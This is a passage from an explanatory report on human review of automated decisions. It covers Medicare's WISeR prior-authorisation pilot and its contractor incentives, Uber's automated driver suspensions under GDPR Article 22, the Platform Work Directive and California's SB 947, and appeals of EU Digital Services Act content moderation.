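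CMS calls an approval a "provisional affirmation" and a refusal a "non-affirmation". An approval lasts 120 days and means that Medicare will probably pay. Software may approve a request by itself, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible, but a clinician has to review every refusal. The public knows little about the contractors' AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points to research in which AI recommendations often influenced the people reviewing them.

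Early figures from Texas suggest that physicians changed results. The contractor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first. These figures cover only one state and a short period.

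If the contractor refuses to authorise the injection, the man in Ohio cannot appeal that refusal. According to CMS's official notice of the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the right to appeal begins when Medicare denies a claim for payment, and the doctor can submit a claim only after giving the injection. To reach an appeal, the doctor must first warn the man in writing that Medicare may not pay, treat him anyway, and submit a claim that Medicare will deny. If neither of them will risk having to pay for the treatment, the man gets no injection and there is no denied claim to appeal.

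A similar problem arose in *Pintarich* because the court found no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. In WISeR, the problem arises because appeal rights attach to the claim, but the refusal that matters to the patient comes earlier. Medicare Advantage avoids this by letting people appeal the refusal itself.

Instead of appealing, the doctor can resubmit the request to CMS's contractor as many times as he likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. This works well when a scan was missing, since resubmitting the request is much quicker than an appeal. But the same contractor answers every time, and the patient, who receives only a copy of the refusal, depends on the doctor to keep trying.

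A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting prior authorisation. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records. Patients and doctors can appeal a denial at that stage, so a doctor can get an appealable decision without first being refused authorisation. However, the doctor has to give the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

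### How the contractors earn their money

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending that their refusals and denials avert, and nothing for approvals. For a refused request, it calculates the payment as follows:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare has been paying in that area for visits that include the treatment. The discount is the share of 2025 claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. It keeps contractors from profiting from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's score on measures such as accuracy and timeliness.

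For example, if the benchmark for a treatment is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, a contractor earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for refusing it with a good quality score, and $202.50 with the lowest score.

The contractor loses that payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if Medicare pays for the treatment after a successful appeal. If CMS has already paid the contractor, it takes the money back. CMS also pays only once per patient for the same treatment, and the contractor bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that these rules discourage wrongful refusals.

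The prospect of reversal probably gives WISeR contractors some incentive to avoid wrongful refusals, but a weak one. After a reversal, a contractor is roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request at once, apart from the cost of the extra reviews. If nobody challenges a wrongful refusal, the contractor still earns $225. If doctors challenged WISeR refusals as often and as successfully as they challenged Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, contractors would lose their payment for about 9% of refusals (11.5% × 80.7%). The real share may well be higher, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing.

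CMS's audits could do more because they can find errors that no patient or doctor has challenged. Inaccurate decisions lower the contractor's quality score, which reduces all its payments for that quarter. CMS can also remove a contractor that is often wrong. But as EFF points out, a poor score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. Under the formula, even a contractor that earned no quality points would keep 90% of its payments unless CMS took further action.

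Paying contractors a flat fee for each review, whatever its result, would remove the reward for refusing requests. Medicare already pays the regional companies that process its claims for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS chose to pay contractors a share of savings instead, partly to test whether that works better. A contractor on a flat fee would also be tempted to review requests carelessly, so audits would still be necessary.

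### Letters that arrived late, blank or not at all

CMS's rules for refusal letters are good. A letter must explain the refusal in detail, say that the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and describe how to request a discussion with a clinician. It must also explain that the doctor can treat the patient anyway and appeal once Medicare denies the claim. If the letter arrives, it gives far better notice than people received under Robodebt.

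EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. In October it published letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March, which Hanson describes:

- On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old.
- On 27 February, CMS wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
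- On 17 March, CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that it had received several complaints. It cited blank or incomplete letters and a pattern of denials that raised questions about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance.

The fourth contractor, Innovaccer, had failed to open its online portal even after CMS extended the deadline by a month. CMS demanded a plan to fix the problem and threatened to withhold payments.

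Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, blamed a rushed start and said it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. It described the problems as technical and said they had not affected clinical review. Even if that is right, a doctor who has not received the reasons for a refusal cannot tell which document to send. The published records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

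Late letters can also work in a contractor's favour. A contractor loses its payment for a denial if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days of the decision. If the letter goes out 23 days after the decision, the doctor has only 97 days left. CMS could prevent this by counting from the day the doctor receives the letter.

According to other records that EFF obtained, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. High refusal rates make timely reasons more important, but they do not prove that the contractors were wrong, since CMS chose these treatments because it suspected overuse.

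About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software would not be ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. For patients, that is much safer than refusing by default, but they still had to wait. In March, doctors dealing with Innovaccer complained that patients were in severe pain, and one described waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that must accompany a claim.

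Average response times can hide this kind of delay. CMS told lawmakers that decisions took one to three days, but according to Healthcare Dive, a group of House Democrats replied that this seemed to measure the time until the contractor decided, not until the doctor received a tracking number. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that patients had once received within about two weeks. A hospital association ran the survey and a Democratic senator published it, so both had an interest in the result, but the findings fit the delays in CMS's own letters.

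### Treatments that patients did not get

The first independent study of the pilot compared its six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026. Steroid injections fell 15% relative to trends elsewhere, and the other targeted treatments fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned the rules or contractors fixed their systems.

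The researchers could not tell whether patients had missed care they needed or avoided care that would not have helped them. They also could not separate requests that contractors refused from requests that doctors never made, because their figures count treatments given. If a doctor stops proposing injections because the paperwork is too much trouble, there is no refusal on record, and the patient may never learn that there was anything to contest.

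CMS says the pilot changes neither what Medicare covers nor anyone's right to appeal a denied claim, and that it protects patients from unnecessary and sometimes harmful procedures. The pilot excludes emergency care, and CMS planned to exempt doctors from review if contractors approve at least 90% of their requests. The agency also cites an earlier prior authorisation scheme for non-emergency ambulance trips. An evaluation found that the scheme did not harm patients' access to care or its quality, and KFF reports that it saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. But Medicare's regular claims processors handled such requests before WISeR, so the ambulance results are weak evidence of how contractors who earn a share of the savings will perform.

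In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice announcing the WISeR pilot was a rule, because it substantially affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). GAO said CMS therefore had to submit the notice to Congress. It also found that the notice effectively transferred authority over some payment decisions to the contractors. GAO's decision did not stop the pilot, but it gave opponents in Congress a faster way to seek its repeal.

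In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR as part of a spending bill. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal resolution. The spending bill stalled, and the temporary law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. As of early December 2026, that law was due to expire on 11 December, giving opponents another chance to cut off funding. Unless they succeed, CMS plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031 and may add more treatments and states.

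## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers: what counts as human review

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a clinician must review every refusal. That protects patients only if the clinician is able and willing to disagree with the software. Uber drivers have contested the same point in Europe, where the law treats a decision very differently if a person genuinely took part in it. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' involvement was much more than a formality. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over suspensions that, it found, no person had reviewed.

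### What Article 22 forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to private companies and most public bodies since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023) reads this as a prohibition in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, as does the Dutch data protection authority. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

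There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the organisation and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

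Suppose the insurer in the washing machine example operates in the EU. It could at least argue that it has to automate claims from its own policyholders to perform their contracts, but it could not argue this about the neighbour, who has no contract with it. A person would have to take part in deciding her claim unless a law authorised the automated refusal or she explicitly agreed to it. In this respect, Article 22 protects people who never chose to deal with an agent better than it protects customers.

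Article 22 also has an odd gap, because it gives the right to contest only to people whose cases a machine decided alone. If an Uber employee studies a driver's case and closes his account by hand, the driver has no right under Article 22 to contest the closure. A deployer can thus escape the whole article by adding a human reviewer, provided the review counts. Under European regulators' guidelines, which Metikoš summarises, it counts only if the reviewer's involvement is more than symbolic and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

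### The reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud brought the leading case on that standard. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the case in detail. Uber told each driver that the decision was final and it would not reactivate the account. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close drivers' accounts. Its software applied dozens of rules to spot signs of fraud, and staff on a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as showing meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

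On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the ruling as saying that Uber had not shown the manual checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

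The two courts differed mainly over what counted as proof of human review. The lower court accepted a description of how review was meant to work, while the appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these drivers' cases. A written protocol alone may not be enough, so a deployer that relies on human review should keep a record of what the reviewer looked at and concluded in each case.

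The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. An interview is useful evidence, since a driver can supply facts missing from the software's data, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But it does not show that the interviewer was free to act on the driver's explanation, because a company could interview every driver and still tell its staff to follow the software.

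In linked rulings on the same day, the court also granted most of the drivers' requests for information about other automated systems. These included Uber's systems for matching passengers with drivers and setting fares, and a fraud probability score used by Ola, another ride-hailing company. However, the court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides, and that people then need an explanation just as much. The limit also gives companies another reason to add a human reviewer for appearances.

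In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in the drivers' favour and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### A fine for suspensions that nobody reviewed

The case behind the 2026 fine began in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers that eventually numbered 171. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The investigation covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

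The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the findings of the Dutch data protection authority. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority ruled that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped both violations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the same ruling and refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

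Uber rejects much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber also told DutchNews that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests it once did, although the wording may be the reporter's.

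Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. That number covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers the practice affected. The size of the fine depends largely on Uber's size. It is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

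Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. It is also still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that resulted from the same French complaint. Appeals against GDPR fines quite often succeed at least partly, so the amount could fall even if the courts uphold the findings.

The authority found no human involvement, so its decision adds little on how thorough a review must be. It is more useful on when the review must happen. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. On that view, a temporary suspension is significant enough that a person must review it before it takes effect, even if the driver can complain later and is soon back at work.

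There is a reasonable argument for letting software suspend a driver before a person reviews the case when it flags possible fraud, because a driver who is inflating fares may overcharge more passengers during the wait. But the software could often do something milder, such as holding back the disputed part of a fare until someone has looked at the trip. The argument hardly applies to low ratings, because they build up over many journeys and a company that has tracked a driver's falling average for weeks can wait another day for a person to read the reviews.

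Human review in advance becomes much harder when the decisions are small and constant. A Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, has brought a class action arguing that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it automatically sets drivers' pay and chooses who is offered each ride. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites a preliminary estimate by economists it hired that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures. Even if they are right, no person could sensibly approve each fare before a driver sees it. It would make more sense to have people check the pricing rules and samples of the results, and to let drivers challenge a pattern of low offers.

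In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would explicitly allow a company to fully automate a decision even where a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use, and companies could more often bring in a person only after the decision had taken effect.

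### How to tell a real review from a token one

At a minimum, the reviewer must be able to change the result. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority added that reviewers must also do so when a case warrants it. Whether they do depends on their working conditions as well as their formal powers. A reviewer who has two minutes per case, or who must justify every disagreement with the system to a manager but never has to justify agreeing, has much less authority in practice than those powers suggest.

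The reviewer also needs evidence that could prove the system wrong. The insurer's claims handler has almost no basis for disagreeing if she reads only the agent's summary, which describes an old stain and a policy that excludes old damage. She needs to open the photographs and the policy itself, where she may notice that the agent read last year's policy. She should also hear from the neighbour, who can supply facts that were never in the file.

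The timing of human review matters most when an action is hard to reverse, like cancelling the neighbour's builder. If the insurer's agent only drafts the refusal and the cancellation, a handler can stop both. A deployer with a good reason to act before review should set a deadline for the review and restore the person's position if the deadline is missed.

Finally, a deployer can measure how often its reviewers disagree with the system. In the early WISeR figures from Texas, physicians approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first, which is good evidence that they were deciding for themselves. A very low rate is harder to interpret. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and the reviewers clear only 5. The software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be accepting whatever it suggests, as people who check a machine's answers often do.

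To find out, the company could give a random 100 of those cases to a second team without revealing what the software concluded. It should mix in some drivers the software had not flagged, or the second team will guess that every case is suspicious. If the second team clears 12 of the 100 and is right, the original reviewers should have cleared about 120 of the 1,000, which means they failed to clear roughly 115 drivers. No court has set a minimum rate of disagreement, and a fixed minimum would be a mistake because it would push reviewers to overturn good decisions.

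### Two newer laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers the kind of decision that Uber automated. It applies to people who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform cannot avoid this through a contract or consent. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a properly reasoned written reply within two weeks.

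The directive also requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe a worker's rights, or to pay compensation if correction is impossible. They must then take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. This resembles the duty that Robodebt lacked, but it does not require platforms to look for workers already affected by the same fault.

A directive requires governments to pass their own laws, and until they do, a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and some countries were running late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU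 as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's governor signed SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must give the employee a separate written notice naming a human contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. But the employer need not explain the decision in the notice, and the law creates no right to appeal to the employer.

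SB 947 probably would not help Uber drivers in California. It protects employees, and a 2020 ballot measure treats most app-based drivers in the state as independent contractors. A June 2026 version of the bill also expressly covered "deactivation" decisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The signed law uses that word only in a clause about what employers must prove in court, and its main duties mention only discipline and termination.

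The three laws differ most in what they ask of the reviewer:

| | GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | A human decides; staff who oversee the system need competence, training and authority | Any person the employer directs to do it |
| **On what evidence** | All the relevant data | Not specified | The system's own data or other supporting information |
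| **When** | Beforehand, or afterwards where an exception applies | Beforehand, and again if the worker asks | Beforehand only |
| **With what power** | To change the decision | To make the decision and override the system | To stop the employer using the system's output |
| **Check on how often reviewers disagree** | None | None, though platforms must evaluate the system's effects at least every two years | None |

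### When a signature is all the review there is

Critics of human review point out that a company can comply by paying someone to click "approve", and then say that a human made the decision. The person affected may be worse off than if the company had openly automated the decision, because Article 22's safeguards no longer apply and the company can blame its reviewer for mistakes.

SB 947 is particularly open to this. Suppose an employer's software recommends dismissing a delivery worker because of low customer ratings. The law allows the reviewer to corroborate that result with the same data that produced it, so she can confirm that the ratings are low and approve the dismissal without asking whether customers were complaining about the worker or about a restaurant's delay. The employer may not use a result she finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but the law doesn't require her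 to look for such problems.

The law mainly protects workers by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once there is proof that it used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then show either that it did not rely primarily on that system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This helps workers, who rarely have access to the company's records, but it also encourages employers to claim that the software was only one factor among several. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is probably less than a careful review would cost in some cases. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, but workers cannot sue under the law themselves, so they depend on an official taking up their complaint.

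The Platform Work Directive does more to let reviewers disagree with the system. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and may not dismiss or punish them for overriding an automated decision. The requirement for written reasons also makes it easier to expose a reviewer who approved a suspension without examining it, since a worker who reads that he was suspended for detours on a certain date can reply that the road was closed. However, the platform conducts the review, and the same managers may be responsible for both the suspension and the review. A worker who gets another poor answer after two weeks still has to go to court or to a regulator.

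Under the GDPR, judges and regulators have been the ones to act against token human review. The Amsterdam court refused to take Uber's word for what its reviewers did, and fines large enough to matter to a global company make token review a risky way to save money. But the process is very slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about suspensions that had begun as early as 2018, and in late 2026 the case is still under appeal. A deployer could show much sooner whether its review is genuine by recording how often its reviewers overrule the system and giving those figures to anyone who challenges a decision, though none of the three laws requires this.

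## Social media moderation in the EU: reasons and appeals at very large scale

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Under the DSA, when a social media platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must give the user reasons and a review, whether software or a person made the decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR lets an Uber driver contest a suspension only if software alone made the decision. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second.

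### What platforms owe their users

Article 17 covers any service that stores content for its users. If the service restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it applies to and how long it lasts;
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the content or the service found it by itself;
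- any use of software to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or contractual term that the service relied on, and why the content breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The statement of reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can challenge the decision effectively. English courts ask for much the same under *Porter*.

Article 20 requires online platforms, except small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the review, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

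Article 21 adds external review by independent dispute bodies. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be impartial, financially independent and expert, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. By September 2026 there were eleven, all free for users. A user can choose any body that covers the dispute, without complaining to the platform first, and can still go to court. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

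### Reasons by the hundred million

According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023. Nobody can trace an entry to a particular post, so the example below is invented. It concerns a nude photograph with both nipples blurred, which the platform's rules allow.

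| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Term relied on | Adult nudity and sexual activity |
| Explanation | The content shows nudity that our rules do not allow |
| Facts | We found the content during our own checks |
| Also illegal? | No |
| Type of content | Image |
| Date posted | 3 December 2025 |
| Date restricted | 3 December 2025 |
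| Detected by software? | Yes |
| Decided by software? | Partly |

Every field in the explanation is filled in, but the photographer still cannot tell why the picture was removed. The software may have failed to detect the blur, or the platform may have judged it too faint, and the photographer would need a different argument in each case. The platform can issue so many explanations because it can send the same one to everyone whose picture it removes under that rule. Only a person or system that had examined this particular picture could add a sentence about the blur.

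Real entries are often vague in this way. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms mostly cited their terms without naming the exact provision, and seldom filled in optional fields that would have given context. According to Heise's *DSA Report*, Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, and people objected mainly to poor reasons for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals.

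The database is also an unreliable count of what platforms do. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with the platforms' own published reports for the second half of 2025. The two should agree on how many restrictions each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms:

| Platform | Restrictions in the database | Restrictions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
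| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Some entries also look wrong. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no entries as fully automated. X's entries typically reached the database a month after the decision, while LinkedIn's arrived the same day.

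A missing or late database entry does not prove that the user received no reasons, because the platform sends those to the user separately. But researchers cannot use the database to find out how often software removes posts by itself if platforms fill in the automation field so differently.

### Complaints to the platform

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

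Since July 2025, platforms have had to report these figures in a common format. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that totals the first such reports from very large platforms, counts 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes in the second half of 2025. Platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. The two totals may not cover the same services, so the increase from 30% does not necessarily mean that moderation got worse. The newer total includes online shops, which reverse far more decisions than most social networks, and leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes.

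The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or reviews them less generously, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

YouTube also accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms reported for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform can warn someone who often files baseless complaints and then temporarily stop processing their complaints. Without a rule like this, spammers could overwhelm the reviewers. However, the platform that made the original decisions also judges which complaints are baseless.

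The reports also don't show how carefully people review complaints. At two minutes each, TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would take about 514,000 hours, or half a year's work for roughly 600 people. A large company could afford that. It could also have software propose every answer and a much smaller team approve them. The review might then be no better than the token reviews Uber's drivers complained of.

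Very few users take their disputes to external bodies, which received 14,989 in those six months, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Many other users probably did not know they had this option. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) criticises platforms for keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret".

### Winning because no evidence arrived

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest dispute bodies. It considers whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If a user's dispute is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default.

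Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March the Centre had decided about 10,300 of them:

- It overturned 1,714 decisions after reviewing the content.
- It upheld 1,193 decisions after reviewing the content.
- It overturned 7,378 decisions by default.

Platforms therefore lost 88% of all decided disputes, but 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Only the lower figure reflects the quality of moderation. The same caution applies to the late-2025 reports, in which 85.5% of external decisions went against platforms, because defaults probably account for much of that figure.

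How often the Centre could review the content depended heavily on the type of dispute:

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a reported post | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

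If a post is still online, the Centre can open the link that the user provides. It needs the platform's help to see a removed post or the post that led to a suspension. The Centre received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, but most were outside its scope, and it could review fewer than 3% of the roughly 5,000 eligible ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

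When a platform sends the content, review can work well. In March 2025, a Romanian user disputed a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok sent the Centre the post in May, and the Centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. The Centre recommended restoring the post and removing the strike against the account, and TikTok told the Centre it had done so.

A default decision is much less useful, because this user would get the same result as someone whom TikTok was right to suspend. If the 35% overturn rate held for all 5,000 eligible suspensions, about 1,750 would have been wrong and 3,250 right, yet the Centre would have decided nearly all of them for the user. The true split could be quite different, because few cases were reviewed and platforms may have supplied the easiest ones. But a platform can reasonably say that a default decision gives it no reason to think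 it made a mistake.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives its newest figures, for October 2025 to September 2026. Disputes rose to 43,000, and the overturn rate after review rose to 74%. A change in the kinds of dispute may explain part of that. Between April and September 2026, fraud and scams became the largest source of eligible disputes. In its first 45 rulings on suspected scams that platforms had left up, the Centre overturned the platform's decision 80% of the time.

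### Why platforms hold evidence back

Up to August 2025, YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre nothing, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. In AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), carried by Black Belt News Network, a YouTube spokesperson gave privacy as the reason, saying the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share users' data. The spokesperson also pointed to YouTube's own appeals system.

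The objection has some force when a dispute involves other people. To judge a reported comment, a reviewer may need the whole thread, including the names and opinions of people who never agreed to take part. The objection is much weaker when a suspended user asks for a review of their own post.

The ODS Network, the dispute bodies' association, argues in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) that the duty to cooperate in good faith already gives platforms a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing what a reviewer needs, and it has asked regulators to confirm this. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, have sections on user reports, statements of reasons and internal complaints, but none on external dispute settlement.

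YouTube and the Appeals Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first items, but this has made little difference so far. Between October 2025 and September 2026 the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

Platforms also argue that many suspensions fall outside Article 21. The article covers decisions about information users provide, and platforms say they suspended these users for their behaviour. The dispute bodies accept this argument in some cases, such as running a network of fake accounts or logging in from a blocked device. They reject it for impersonation, because people impersonate others through names, pictures and posts, and for repeated violations, because each strike was for a particular post.

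One refusal that ODS Network reproduces mentions only the user's behaviour and "account integrity and authenticity", without identifying a post or a specific rule. The Network says such arguments have excluded thousands of cases. As in *Pintarich*, the organisation that made the decision can avoid review by classifying the decision as something else. The Network sensibly proposes that a platform that calls a case behavioural should have to show evidence that the user's content played no part.

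Some failures may be technical. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from start to finish, so they have trouble finding the data a reviewer needs. Two of them work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and so have an interest in the system, but this point partly defends the platforms. The Appeals Centre also says that platforms sometimes cannot locate a post, and sometimes send the user's profile text instead.

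Finally, platforms object to the cost. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the industry association CCIA Europe, points out that platforms usually pay the dispute body's fee even when they win. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), which draws on experience with an industry working group, contrasts this with the laboratory experiment that inspired Article 21. External review made platforms' decisions more accurate in that experiment, but complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, platforms paid only if they lost, and the decisions were binding.

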